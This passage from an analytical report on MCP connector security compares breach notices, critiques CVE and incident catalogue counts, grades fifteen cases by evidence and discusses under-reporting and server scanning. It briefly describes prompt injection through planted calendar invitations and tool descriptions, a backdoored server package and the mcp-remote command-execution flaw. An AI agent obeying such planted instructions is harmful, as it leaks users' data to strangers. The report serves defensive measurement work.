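| First and last known access | 1: exact start, no last use of a stolen token | 1: discovery on 4 June; the press took the launch on 1 May as the start |
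| How the company found it | 1: "unusual behaviour" in one system | 0: Asana found the bug itself but did not explain how |
| The flaw and whose code held it | 0: somewhere in the MCP server | 1: a bug in Asana's server, without technical detail |
| Data and credentials affected | 2: session tokens but no passwords; details of copied data went to each customer | 1: types of data, but not whether anyone saw them |
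| Number of customers | 1: 56 projects, customers not counted | 2: about 1,000 |
| What customers must do | 2: detailed steps and a template for agencies | 1: general advice to check logs and AI-generated summaries |
| What remains unknown | 1: a further account promised, open questions not listed | 1: exposure described only as potential |
| Total out of 14 | 8 | 7 |

The totals are almost equal, but Mittwald put its facts on its own website within three days of noticing the intruder, while the public got most of Asana's from other people. The totals also weight every item equally, although different readers need different items. Mittwald gave its customers nearly everything they needed to act, but it scored zero on the one item needed by people who run MCP servers at other companies, so they got almost nothing they could use.

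### A model notice

The invented Dublin company whose customers' access tokens were stolen could publish this notice on the afternoon of the discovery, on a status page that doesn't run on its own servers:

> **Theft of access tokens from our calendar connector (Monday 9 November 2026, 17:00)**
>
> An intruder copied the access tokens of all 400 customers who use our hosted calendar connector, and used at least one to read a customer's calendar. We have spoken to that customer. A token allowed the intruder to read, change and delete appointments. We do not store your passwords, so the intruder could not take them from us. Our logs go back 30 days. The first access that we know of was on Friday 6 November at 22:10, and the last was today at 08:40. One of our engineers found the intrusion at 09:00 today while looking into a slow server. The flaw was in our own code, not in the MCP software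 kit. Our code did not check whether a caller was entitled to the token it asked for. We cancelled all the tokens at 09:50 and fixed the flaw at 11:30. Please reconnect your calendar, because the connector will not work until you do. Please also ask your calendar provider for its record of our connector's activity since Friday evening, and look for searches or changes that your staff did not make. Replace any passwords or door codes that someone has typed into an appointment. We do not yet know whether the intruder used the other 399 tokens, changed any appointments or kept copies of what they read. We have no evidence about who it was. We will post the next update by 17:00 on Wednesday, even if we have nothing new to report.

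## Counting the flaws and incidents already on record

If the Dublin company posts its notice, the theft of the tokens may appear in several public catalogues or in none. Each catalogue has its own rule for what to include, and most list flaws rather than incidents. These rules are one reason published totals for MCP differ so much. For the first months of 2026, one writer counted nine vulnerabilities and another counted more than 30.

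### What gets into each catalogue

The CVE list covers vulnerabilities in identifiable products. The Dublin company's flaw would qualify, but the company might never request a CVE number because only it could fix the flaw. Thefts and servers left open by mistake don't get CVE records.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, copies every CVE record and used to add a severity score and a list of affected products. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up. NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April it would add these details only to priority records. It also no longer routinely scores records that already have a score, and it moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. The database still lists every record, so it can still be used to count CVEs, but a count by severity or product will tend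 to miss obscure servers.

Projects publish their own security advisories on GitHub, and these can cover flaws that have no CVE number. Some flaws have both a GitHub number and a CVE number, so duplicates are easy to miss when a list gives only one. *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of MCP attacks and flaws, lists a flaw in a server for the Neo4j database only by its GitHub number, although it is also CVE-2025-10193. Shi and colleagues found 25 advisories in the repositories of 100 popular servers, and these overlapped with the NVD, so advisories without a CVE number may come mostly from smaller projects. Advisories under embargo do not appear in any public list, and most of Padilla's were still under embargo when he published.

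Malicious packages have a separate numbering system. Record *MAL-2026-4774* in OSV, a public database of open-source security problems, describes an MCP server with a backdoor that could run outside code on the user's machine. One of the server's tools also sent the user's messages and access token to a fixed address. That address works only inside a private network, so most users' messages would not have reached the package's author. A search of the CVE list would not find this record.

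The Vulnerable MCP Project, a database maintained by volunteers, lists demonstrations as well as flaws, so it includes prompt injection attacks that don't rely on a bug in any product's code. In *Your MCP Server Is Probably Vulnerable*, Blaine reported that it had 50 entries, 13 of them critical. Several security companies also keep timelines of MCP "breaches" or "incidents", but their criteria for inclusion are looser than those words suggest.

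Three other catalogues cover AI in general. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. It relies mostly on press reports, so it will usually miss a breach that no journalist wrote about. The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, sorts news stories by machine. Anyone can submit an incident to MITRE's sharing scheme, but only a group of trusted contributors receives the reports, with identifying details removed. MITRE (2025) planned to speed up this exchange. That may help the contributors, but outsiders can't count the reports or check whether any describes the Dublin theft.

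### How a vulnerability became an incident

The OECD's monitor distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which harm could occur. In April 2026 it used the incident category for OX Security's findings about how the MCP kits start local programs.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes a demonstration on six live platforms and estimates how many servers were vulnerable. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Anthropic's MCP Exposes AI Systems to Remote Code Execution* turned this into "live exploitation, affecting millions of users and over 200,000 servers".

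The reason given for the label is "a confirmed cyber-espionage campaign" in which intruders used AI agents to break into organisations. OX, however, had found a weakness in other people's software. The news article behind the entry apparently discussed both, and the monitor's software combined them into one event in which the flaw made the espionage possible.

A second OECD entry, *Security Risks of Autonomous AI Agents Using MCP in Enterprises*, has a similar error. Its summary includes the words "No actual incident reported", but according to the explanation below it, the event "qualifies as an AI Incident". Counting by label would add two incidents, although neither entry identifies a victim of an MCP flaw. The OECD warns readers not to treat these entries as its official view. The monitor is useful for finding articles, but someone has to read them before counting any incidents.

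### From 119 search results to 24 vulnerabilities

Counting CVE records seems easier because each has a number. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes its count in enough detail for others to check it.

1. They searched the CVE list for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in records from January 2025 to February 2026 and got 119 results.
2. They removed duplicates and numbers that were only reserved or had been rejected, which left 108.
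3. They read the descriptions. "MCP" also has meanings in chip packaging, Linux drivers, industrial control and healthcare, and 72 of the 108 records concerned one of those. This left 36.
4. They dropped eight records that mentioned the protocol only in passing, without a specific server, client or software kit. This left 28.
5. They dropped four more with incomplete or unconfirmed information and kept 24.

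The third step should have removed at least one of the 24 records. NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail* (2025) describes a bug in a Linux sound driver called nvhdmi-mcp, which has nothing to do with AI, so at most 23 records belong in the count. He and colleagues had two people review 30 of the excluded records, but that check could not catch records wrongly kept, such as this one.

More seriously, the table lacks two of the best-known MCP vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-49596 in MCP Inspector and CVE-2025-6514 in the mcp-remote program. The paper mentions both elsewhere, and according to its abstract, the filter kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories.

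The table by He and colleagues seems to be incomplete because a search or an export stopped partway down a sorted list. Seventeen of its 24 records have 2025 CVE numbers. Sorted as text in descending order, these run from 9654 to 66414. *mcp-security-workshop* gives 18 CVE numbers from 2025. Six of them sort at or above 66414, and He and colleagues list five of those six. They list none of the other twelve, which sort below 66414 and include those for Inspector and mcp-remote. The paper mentions no such limit, so this is an inference from the table, but the pattern is unlikely to be chance.

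The severity figures come from the same partial sample. He and colleagues rate 14 of the 24 flaws as critical, seven as high, two as medium and one as low, so 87.5% are high or critical. They advise caution because the sample is small, but the ratings are also doubtful. Three of the 14 critical flaws are in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. The paper's reference for one of them gives a score between 8 and 9, below the 9.0 threshold for "critical". PolicyLayer's *MCP Incidents*, one of the company lists, describes each of the three as medium when taken alone.

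The dates need even more care. The paper's chart puts 14 of the 24 vulnerabilities in January 2025, when the protocol was two months old. For 20 of the records the researchers had only a year, which their software turned into 1 January. They explain this for January 2025 but call the seven records in January 2026 the "next clear burst". At least six of those seven must also have had only a year, because no more than 14 of the 20 fit into January 2025. Since the data ends in February, the seven did come out early in 2026, but the chart can't show in which month. Exact dates were available at least for the sound driver, since MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) gives its time of publication to the millisecond.

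### Why the other counts differ

Shi and colleagues started from almost the same number of search results, 116, but kept 35, all in open-source servers. He and colleagues counted servers, clients and kits, but only 11 of their 24 records concern servers, and one of those is the sound driver. The missing part of He and colleagues' list probably explains the gap. A difference in definitions can't explain it, because Shi and colleagues used the narrower definition and still found more. For example, Shi and colleagues discuss CVE-2025-5276, the flaw in Markdownify, which sorts below the point where He and colleagues' table stops.

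Neither search could find flaws that never got a CVE number. Shi and colleagues found 18 such flaws in public issues, about a third of their sample. They read issues only for popular servers, so the share could be quite different for servers in general.

Three further counts are in circulation:

- Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro, used a keyword filter and then a language model to check the matches.
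- *MCP Security 2026* (2026), a blog post from March, has the figure of more than 30 in two months, which Blaine and Kumar, in *MCP Security Statistics 2026*, repeat.
- Dumbris (2026), in *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, set out to list every confirmed record for the first quarter.

| Count | Period | Products covered | CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | January 2025 to February 2026 | Servers, clients and kits | 24 |
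| Shi and colleagues | Up to February 2026 | Open-source servers | 35 |
| Girnus and colleagues | 2025 | Servers | 95 |
| *MCP Security 2026* | January and February 2026 | Servers, clients and infrastructure | More than 30 |
| Dumbris | January to March 2026 | Anything related to MCP | 9 |

Girnus and colleagues' count of 95 records for MCP servers in 2025 is probably too high. Such a record would normally contain the letters "MCP", and Shi and colleagues found only 116 records containing them in the whole NVD a few weeks later, many of them about other things. Girnus and colleagues also report 102 records for MCP servers since 2018, with none in 2024, so the remaining seven apparently date from before the protocol existed.

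The severity figure in the Trend Micro report is also far below the one in He and colleagues' paper, with 38.2% of MCP server flaws rated high or critical against 87.5%. The report's category figures must include unscored records, because 48.9% of all its scored AI vulnerabilities are high or critical, yet each of its eight categories falls below that. The two percentages therefore don't measure the same thing, because 38.2% is too low as a share of scored flaws and 87.5% comes from a sample with a large part missing.

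The claim of "more than 30 in two months" can be consistent with the figures of 24 and 35. It covers clients and infrastructure, which Shi and colleagues left out, and it doesn't depend on the search that seems to have lost part of He and colleagues' list. It may also use different dates. The three flaws in mcp-server-git have 2025 numbers, but the security company Cyata disclosed them on 20 January 2026, so they could be counted in either year. Girnus and colleagues forecast 180 to 280 new records for MCP servers in 2026, or 30 to 47 in an average two months, so the claim is at least plausible.

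However, the 30 flaws may not all date from those two months. The worst flaw in the blog post's introduction has a score of 9.6 and affects a package with nearly half a million downloads. That package is evidently mcp-remote, whose flaw became public in July 2025. Blaine names mcp-remote as the worst case right after giving the total for January and February 2026. He also narrows "servers, clients, and infrastructure" to "servers", and "over 30" to 30.

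Dumbris's nine is too low to be a full count for the quarter if He and colleagues' seven records from 2026 are even roughly complete for two of its three months and the blog post is roughly right. Dumbris also writes that MCP had no CVE records in 2024 and 2025, which is wrong, because Inspector and mcp-remote both had records in that period. MCP servers alone probably had between 35 and 95 CVE records by early 2026.

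### Fifteen cases on the ladder of evidence

None of these totals counts incidents. The company timelines appear to, but most of their entries are flaws or demonstrations.

*A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025), published by AuthZed, lists nine "breaches", the first two of which are Invariant Labs' demonstrations with WhatsApp and GitHub. Its entry for a Figma connector describes, under "data breached", what an attacker could have reached. Zealynx, which sells security audits, says its index of 16 incidents excludes proofs of concept "without production impact", yet the first two entries are the same two demonstrations. It also promises primary sources but cites AuthZed's timeline for five of the 16. PolicyLayer's 24 "incidents" include an academic paper about a new kind of attack, and only two entries are labelled "in the wild". *mcp-security-workshop*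 is more open about its contents, since its stated rule admits published demonstrations and CVE records.

Some later accounts of the mcp-remote flaw overstate its known effects. The program lets an AI application on a user's machine connect to a remote server. During login, the server supplies a web address for the browser to open, and mcp-remote passed this address to the operating system's command line without checking it. A malicious server could therefore run commands on the user's machine. JFrog, a software security company, disclosed the flaw in July 2025, and version 0.1.16 fixed it. The package had more than 437,000 downloads, which *MCP Security 2026* reports as "437,000 compromised downloads". *mcp-security-workshop* has a correct entry for the flaw and a second one, based on a Docker blog post, about compromises "across hundreds of thousands of developer environments". However,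 the download count doesn't measure how many people used the package. Users were in danger only if they connected to a malicious server, and neither catalogue names anyone who did.

The table sorts 14 cases from these lists by the highest level the public evidence supports. It also includes the Mittwald case, which happened after the lists came out.

| Case | Made public | Level | Evidence of a real victim |
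|---|---|---|---|
| mcp-remote | July 2025 | Vulnerability | None |
| Anthropic's Filesystem server | August 2025 | Vulnerability | None |
| Framelink Figma server | October 2025 | Vulnerability | None |
| mcp-server-git | January 2026 | Vulnerability (three, usable together) | None |
| Asana | June 2025 | Exposure, probably a breach | Asana's statement that customers' data may have reached other customers |
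| WhatsApp server | April 2025 | Demonstration | None |
| GitHub server | May 2025 | Demonstration | None |
| MCP Inspector | June 2025 | Demonstration | None |
| Smithery | October 2025 | Demonstration on a live service | Researchers obtained a real credential |
| Microsoft MarkItDown server | January 2026 | Demonstration | None |
| Start of local programs (OX Security) | April 2026 | Demonstration on six live platforms | None named |
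| nginx-ui | March 2026 | Exploitation | None named; PolicyLayer and Kumar report attacks |
| LiteLLM (CVE-2026-42271) | April 2026 | Exploitation | None named; the flaw is on the US government's KEV list |
| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Very likely a breach | None named; malicious code and downloads |
| Mittwald | November 2026 | Breach | Mittwald's own timeline, with 56 compromised projects |

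Mittwald is the only confirmed incident among the fifteen, and it was also a breach. Asana and postmark-mcp probably involved breaches too. Attackers have used the flaws in LiteLLM and in nginx-ui, a web server control panel that checked logins at only one of its two MCP addresses. Both cases likely had real victims, but no system is publicly known to have been compromised. Counting all of these would give five incidents. The financial firm in CYFIRMA's report would be a sixth, but outsiders cannot confirm that it exists.

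Smithery is the hardest case to classify. The company hosts MCP servers for others, and in October 2025 the security company GitGuardian found that a customer's build settings could make Smithery's system package files from its own home directory. Those files included a token that controlled more than 3,000 applications, most of them customers' MCP servers. An intruder with that token could have read the customers' traffic and the keys in it. If GitGuardian had no permission to test the live service, its own access was an incident under the strict definition, and the leak of the token was a breach. The table lists the case as a demonstration because the researchers are the only people known to have got in. It would also be reasonable to count it as a breach, but the classification of OX Security's six platforms would then need to be reconsidered.

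### Rules for a count that others can check

Most of the errors above come from mixing different things in one column. A few rules would prevent them:

1. **Keep flaws and incidents in separate lists.** An exploited flaw belongs in the list of flaws, marked as exploited, until somebody identifies a system that an intruder entered.
2. **Use one row per event.** Mittwald's first breach is one event, not 56. OX Security's disclosure takes up one row in Zealynx's index, with nine CVE numbers, but at least three entries in PolicyLayer's list. The CVE numbers should go in a column of their own.
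3. **Give each row an evidence grade and say who established it.** This means following a claim back to its first source. If five lists repeat AuthZed's timeline, they still provide only one piece of evidence.
4. **Record the date of the event and the date of publication separately.** At Asana, about six weeks passed between the launch of the faulty server and the first public report. If only the year is known, the month should stay blank.
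5. **Merge duplicates by reading them.** Matching CVE numbers is a good start but can mislead. PolicyLayer attaches the number of the Inspector flaw from 2025 to OX Security's disclosure of April 2026, so an automatic merge would combine two separate problems.
6. **Keep downloads and reachable servers out of the column for victims.** They show how many people might have been at risk.

The Dublin company's theft would then look like this:

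```
event        theft of access tokens from a hosted calendar connector
grade        breach
established  by the company, in its notice
began        6 November 2026 (first access known)
discovered   9 November 2026
published    9 November 2026
CVE number   none
affected     400 customers' tokens copied, 1 calendar known to be read
```

If the company reports on Wednesday that the intruder read 30 more calendars, the last line changes but the count of incidents stays at one.

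## Why breaches may go unreported, and reasons to doubt that many do

Only one of the fifteen cases, Mittwald's, is a confirmed incident. Either breaches through MCP connections are rare, or most never reach a public list. Good evidence supports both explanations, but nearly all of it comes from other kinds of cyber incident.

### From a leak to a catalogue entry

Suppose the planted invitation from the earlier example really does send the lawyer's appointments to a stranger. The leak will appear in a list of MCP incidents only if all of the following happen:

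1. Some system keeps a trace of it.
2. Somebody notices the trace or the damage.
3. An investigator works out that the appointments left through the calendar connector.
4. The law firm has a duty to report the leak, or a reason to report it anyway.
5. The report becomes public.
6. Someone who keeps a catalogue files the case under MCP.

### Breaches that nobody notices

Many MCP servers log little or nothing, and a prompt injection leaves log entries that look like ordinary activity. Surveys of victims can't show how many breaches go undetected for these reasons, because firms can't report breaches they never detected. The UK science ministry's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, and it warns that it could count only breaches that organisations had identified and were willing to mention.

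The person who notices a breach may be a trainee who sees an odd guest on an appointment and has to decide whether to bother anyone. In *Predictors of employees' cyber incident reporting intention* (2026), employees were much more likely to say they would report an incident if they had "psychological safety", roughly the belief that speaking up won't be held against them. They were less likely to say they would report incidents that seemed minor. The study measured intentions, and it is easier to say you would report an incident than to report one. The finding about minor incidents is still worrying for connectors, because a leak through one often looks like just an extra guest or an email nobody remembers sending.

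### Breaches with an unknown cause

A firm may discover that an outsider has its clients' names but never find out how. *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations* (Ali and Hicks, 2026) reports that the security consultancy Mandiant didn't know how the intruder had got in for 34% of its 2024 cases, even though its clients were paying for an investigation. England's health department had no data on how the attackers got in for any of the five ransomware attacks reported to it that year under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the UK's reporting law for essential services.

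Connectors also make breaches harder to trace. If an intruder steals a token from the connector and uses it a week later at the calendar company, the company's log shows a valid credential. An investigator who stops there will record the cause as "stolen credentials", a standard category in industry statistics, and won't mention the connector.

Sometimes investigators know the cause of a breach, but the victim's lawyers keep it out of the report. In the United States, people who sue a company can demand its documents, including a forensic report showing that it left a server open, but work that a lawyer directs is often protected. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 incident responders and 16 people in insurance. It reports that cyber insurers typically send a policyholder first to a lawyer, who then directs the technical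 investigators. The lawyers' approaches varied, but a majority of participants discouraged investigators from producing formal reports or putting repair steps in writing. Some lawyers suggested edits that obscured the root cause, and lawyers typically advised against sharing written findings with insurers or regulators. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) attributes the lawyers' dominant role partly to their supposed ability to keep such findings confidential.

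These interviews mostly concern US law and incidents serious enough to involve an insurer. Lawyers also make sure their clients send the notices the law requires, so a breach would probably become public through a notice that doesn't mention the connector.

### Reasons to keep quiet

Many breaches, such as the theft of the French games company's source code, fall below every legal threshold for reporting. Whether they become public depends on what the victim stands to gain or lose by disclosing them.

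DSIT found that 43% of UK businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months. Of these, 40% had told someone outside the business about the most disruptive one. Among those that had told nobody outside, 72% said it wasn't significant enough to report, 10% didn't know whom to tell and 5% thought reporting it would make no difference. Fear for the firm's reputation was not among the most common answers.

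The survey is good evidence about trivial events but weak evidence about serious ones, such as the theft of a customer's files. The median cost of the worst breach was £0, which suggests that firms have little to hide, but DSIT counts a phishing email as an attack even if nobody falls for it, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced nothing except phishing. A manager who had concealed a serious breach might also not admit it to a government interviewer.

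*When do businesses report cybercrime?* (Kemp, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2021) combined three earlier rounds of the same survey, covering 4,433 businesses. Among the victims, 39.5% had told someone outside the business, but only 8.0% had told a public authority. Victims most often told the company they already paid to look after their security. Of the businesses that had told someone, 0.07% said the incident "was publicly declared". After weighting, that is less than one business in the sample, so public disclosure was too rare for the survey to measure.

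Kemp and colleagues also found that businesses were more likely to report incidents that had harmed them. If this applies to connectors, unreported breaches are on average less harmful than reported ones, at least in the victims' view. If a stranger copies a firm's documents, the firm may not notice any harm until a competitor uses them.

The motives for silence in serious cases are easier to describe than to measure:

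- **Liability and reputation.** According to Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, the report of a Harvard workshop, companies keep incidents secret because they fear liability. An admission that an AI assistant obeyed a stranger's invitation would also be embarrassing for a law firm.
- **Contracts.** A company that hosts connectors may have promised to tell its customers about a breach, while a confidentiality clause stops both sides from telling anyone else. Everyone affected then knows, and the public doesn't.
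- **Insurance.** A policyholder has to tell the insurer in order to claim, but that report is private. Kemp and colleagues found no association between having insurance and reporting an incident, so insurance may not matter much in either direction.
- **Nobody to tell.** A one-person project may have no security address. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, examined 8,060 servers listed on MCP marketplaces and found that 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. A user who suspects one of these may write to an author who has moved on.

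People who run a local server for themselves are more like the individuals in *Understanding Human and Interface Design Factors in Canadian Cybercrime Reporting* (2026), who reported 31% of 411 incidents. One of their main reasons for not reporting was that they didn't know where to do so, at 22%, about twice the share among UK businesses. Someone whose leak came through a free program from a public download site has even less idea where to report it.

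### Reports that never become public

Reporting an incident to an authority usually doesn't make it public. To find out what organisations had reported under the NIS Regulations in 2024, Ali and Hicks had to send 22 freedom-of-information requests, and some authorities still refused to describe the attacks. They counted 30 cybersecurity reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had recorded 89 "highly significant and significant" incidents in the twelve months to August 2024. Ali and Hicks infer that about two-thirds of such incidents may be missing from the mandatory reporting scheme.

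That comparison is loose, as they partly acknowledge. The NCSC also deals with organisations that the regulations don't cover, the two periods differ by four months, and five of the 30 reports came from a single breach at one supplier. The gap does show how little a mandatory scheme may reveal about a country's serious incidents, though it doesn't follow that two-thirds of victims broke the law.

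A better test needs a list of victims that doesn't depend on their honesty, and the FBI once had one. In July 2022, its agents got into the control panel of the Hive ransomware gang and could see whom it was attacking. They offered decryption keys to more than 1,300 victims, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*. The FBI's director estimated that only 20% had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). He gave the figure at a press conference, without a published method. These victims also knew they had been attacked, because the gang was demanding money from them, whereas a leak through a connector may go unnoticed, so that nobody ever considers reporting it.

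The lowest figure comes from Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022). In *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*, they estimated that databases of public incidents contain about 3% of all cyber incidents in the United States. Using more than 30,000 insurance policies and more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents, they divided the rate of insurance claims by the rate of public incidents for companies of a given revenue. If the ratio was ten, for example, they assumed that one incident in ten was public. They then applied these ratios to companies of every size.

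The 3% figure mostly reflects very small companies, which are the majority in America. Under-reporting was about 100 times worse at low-revenue companies than at high-revenue ones, where most incidents became public. At companies of the same size, ransomware was about seven times as under-reported as hacking, though with wide uncertainty. Sangari and colleagues suggest this is because notification laws covered stolen data but not ransom demands. If company size matters as much for connector breaches, one at a company like Asana has a fair chance of becoming public, while one at a ten-person law firm has very little.

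The list of companies contained too many very small ones, which exaggerates under-reporting. Other problems understate it. Losses below the policy's deductible produce no claim, and only about half of the insured businesses in DSIT's survey said they would tell their insurer about a breach. The published formula also divides claims by years of insurance cover but divides public incidents only by the number of companies, although those incidents span decades. If the team calculated the share that way, the true figure is below 3%.

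Some unreported breaches will be reported later. Researchers who analysed breach records from eight US states found that larger breaches took longer to surface, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*. MCP is two years old, so some of its breaches from 2026 may not become public until 2027.

Other breaches are already public, but anyone who counts MCP incidents by searching for the protocol's name will miss a breach notification letter that blames "a third-party integration." Someone could estimate how many breaches such searches miss by taking the sample letters that California publishes and asking each sender whether an agent's connector was involved.

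Anyone who applies a general reporting rate to MCP should therefore check what "reported" means. The 40% figure covers reports to anyone at all, the 20% covers reports to law enforcement, the 8% covers reports to any public authority, and the 3% covers incidents that reach a public database. None includes breaches that the victim never noticed, and none requires anyone to have identified a connector as the cause. For the same kind of victim and harm, the share that reaches an MCP catalogue is probably lower than the general rate.

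### The case that few breaches are hidden

A sceptic can accept everything above about low reporting rates and still think the record is short because few breaches have occurred.

Many servers have nothing worth stealing. Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 entries from six MCP marketplaces and found that more than half were of little value, including copies, abandoned projects and placeholders with nothing to break into. Anyone who estimates breaches by multiplying a marketplace's advertised total by an attack rate will therefore start with a number about twice too large.

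This is a strong argument against large estimates, but it doesn't show that the number is close to zero. Guo and colleagues also found that 11.2% of the valid servers, or about 900, contained code that may call sensitive functions, most often for authentication. That doesn't prove that anyone runs the code with real data. But even an experimental server can hold a valuable key, as the Lisbon student's weather server did, and the open Clawdbot gateways held credentials for several services at once.

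Another reason to doubt that many breaches go unreported is that attackers have easier ways in. Ali and Hicks quote figures from the telecoms company Verizon for 9,891 breaches, in which 22% began with abused credentials, 20% with exploited vulnerabilities and 16% with phishing. A criminal who can buy a password doesn't need to learn how tool descriptions work. This probably explains much of the scarcity of reported breaches in MCP's first year. However, Verizon's data ends in October 2024, the month before Anthropic published MCP, so it doesn't cover the period when connectors were common. A breach that used a token stolen through a connector could also be counted under "abused credentials". And the argument doesn't apply to accidents such as Asana's, which happen without an attacker.

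The most persuasive reason to doubt that many breaches go unreported is that a security company gains publicity by finding a real victim of an MCP attack, and dozens of companies are looking. Koi published its findings on postmark-mcp within ten days of the package's first appearance, and UpGuard brought Asana's bug to public attention. If victims were common, the sceptic argues, somebody would have publicised more of them by now. Confidentiality only partly explains the shortage, because incident responders can publish totals without naming clients, as Mandiant does every year.

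Outsiders can examine malicious packages and open servers, but they are much less able to detect a leak inside a company, where only employees and investigators working under a lawyer's instructions see the logs. Koi could find the line of code that copied emails, but it could not name anyone whose emails the package had copied. Annual totals help only if someone records the connector as the cause.

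Finally, firms that sell protection benefit from suggesting that many breaches are hidden. This is a good reason to distrust their numbers, including several of the MCP "incident" lists. Cybersecurity Dive reported a similar problem with a survey about companies that fail to report breaches. Scott Kimpel, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, called it "too high-level to draw many firm conclusions", and it left key terms undefined. Sangari and colleagues used data from Verisk, which serves insurers and employed some of the team, so even the 3% figure doesn't come from a disinterested party. But DSIT, Kemp and colleagues, and the FBI don't sell MCP scanners, and they also found that most victims don't report.

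The sceptic is probably right that there aren't dozens of hidden cases as large as Mittwald's. Breaches of that size involve many customers, trigger legal duties and attract journalists. The evidence on company size and on harm suggests that the missing cases are mostly smaller: leaks at small firms, stolen keys on personal machines, and accidental disclosures that nobody traced to an assistant. The main exception is theft of source code and other business secrets, which can be very expensive and which a private company often has no duty to report.

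### What would raise reporting

Operators can't report a breach that left no trace, so they need better logs first. After that, the choice is mainly between making reporting safer and requiring it.

Aviation has the longest record of making it safe to report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 100,000 reports of near misses a year. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go straight to the regulator that can punish a pilot, and NASA staff quickly remove identifying details. *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"* proposes a similar system for cybersecurity. *Learning from safety science* (2025), a review of safety reporting systems, recommends that cybersecurity schemes be voluntary, independent and free of punishment, and that they give feedback to people who report.

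The 100,000 reports show that people will describe their mistakes when it is safe to do so, but nobody knows what fraction of near misses they report, because the total is unknown. A near miss is also different from a breach. For the law firm, a near miss would be an invitation whose planted instructions the lawyer spotted before she clicked "allow". Operators would learn a great deal about attacks from a scheme that collected such cases, but it would not add any breaches to the record. A company that has had a breach also fears lawsuits from its customers, which a regulator's promise of leniency doesn't prevent.

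Legislators could deal with that fear by barring confidential incident reports from use in court, while leaving the underlying logs available to anyone who sues. People whose data leaked could object that they would lose the clearest account of what went wrong. That loss seems acceptable only if the scheme publishes the causes, with names removed. MITRE's scheme for sharing AI incident reports would not meet that condition, because outsiders can't see the reports. Employers can take a simpler step now by making clear to staff that nobody will be punished for reporting an odd appointment.

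Compulsory reporting has a mixed record. Besides the gap they found between NIS reports and the NCSC's count, Ali and Hicks cite figures showing that 11 of 20 reports to the Scottish government in 2024 missed the 72-hour deadline. A bill that the UK government introduced in November 2025 would widen the duty to report to include events "capable of having" an adverse effect. That should produce more reports, but Ali and Hicks point out that the bill doesn't settle whether researchers would have access to them.

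Registries could do more about malicious servers. A rule could require them to state why they removed a server, keep that explanation public and warn other registries. Sharing warnings matters because 41.9% of the projects that Guo and colleagues studied appeared on more than one marketplace, so a server removed from one can remain available on another. Such a rule would have helped people who came across postmark-mcp after its author deleted it. It would not have helped with the Mittwald or Asana incidents, which involved the companies' own services, and a registry usually can't identify who has installed a local server.

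The easiest improvement would be for authorities to add a question to their existing breach forms asking whether an AI agent or one of its connectors played a part. They could publish the yearly totals without naming anyone. Many firms would have to answer "don't know", and the number of those answers would be worth publishing too.

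## Measuring how many servers are exposed or flawed

Breach reports would miss breaches that nobody noticed, even if the forms asked about connectors. Researchers have therefore measured how many MCP servers strangers can reach and how many contain flaws, which is easier to observe. Their totals range from 640 to 200,000 servers, and the share with a problem ranges from about 2% to 92%, mostly because the studies counted different things.

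### How a scan finds a server

MCP servers have no complete list and no fixed port, so a scan starts by collecting candidates. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for machines on the internet, for traces such as a session identifier in a reply or the text `tools/list`. They found 28,715 different addresses. Padilla drew on eleven sources, including those two search engines, public logs of website certificates, GitHub, package download sites and MCP directories.

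The scanner then sends each candidate an `initialize` message, which a client uses to open a connection. An MCP server replies with its protocol version and capabilities, while an ordinary website returns an error or a web page. Only 7,973 of Zhou and colleagues' candidates, or 28%, passed this test, so a total based on unconfirmed search results can be several times too high. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers that passed by hand and found one false match.

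Even a confirmed total can be too high, because one service may answer at several addresses. When Zhou and colleagues closely examined 1,118 of the servers they found, they discarded 387 as duplicates. If duplicates are as common in the whole set, the 7,973 addresses belong to about 5,200 separate services. Protocol changes can also make a scanning method less complete. Repeating the search for session identifiers could miss servers that support only the July 2026 revision, which dropped those identifiers.

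None of these measurements cover local servers or servers behind a company firewall. Padilla thinks most MCP servers may be local, but nobody has a count.

### Live servers, registry entries and source code

An outsider can only learn whether an operator, such as a law firm, has turned on the login by scanning live servers. But a scan reveals little about the code, and testing thoroughly for flaws means attacking someone else's machine.

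Registry entries are easier to collect, and the registry keeps their earlier versions. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) copied the whole official registry in August 2026, with 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 370 had kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Most of these moves were probably routine, but clients that had already installed the server got no notice. The registry does not store tool descriptions, so it would have no record of a publisher planting instructions in one, as in CYFIRMA's case of the financial firm.

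A registry entry also doesn't show that anyone runs the server. Registry totals are hard to interpret without a date because they can change quickly. Bharti (2026) found in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* that the official registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 entries in 89 days.

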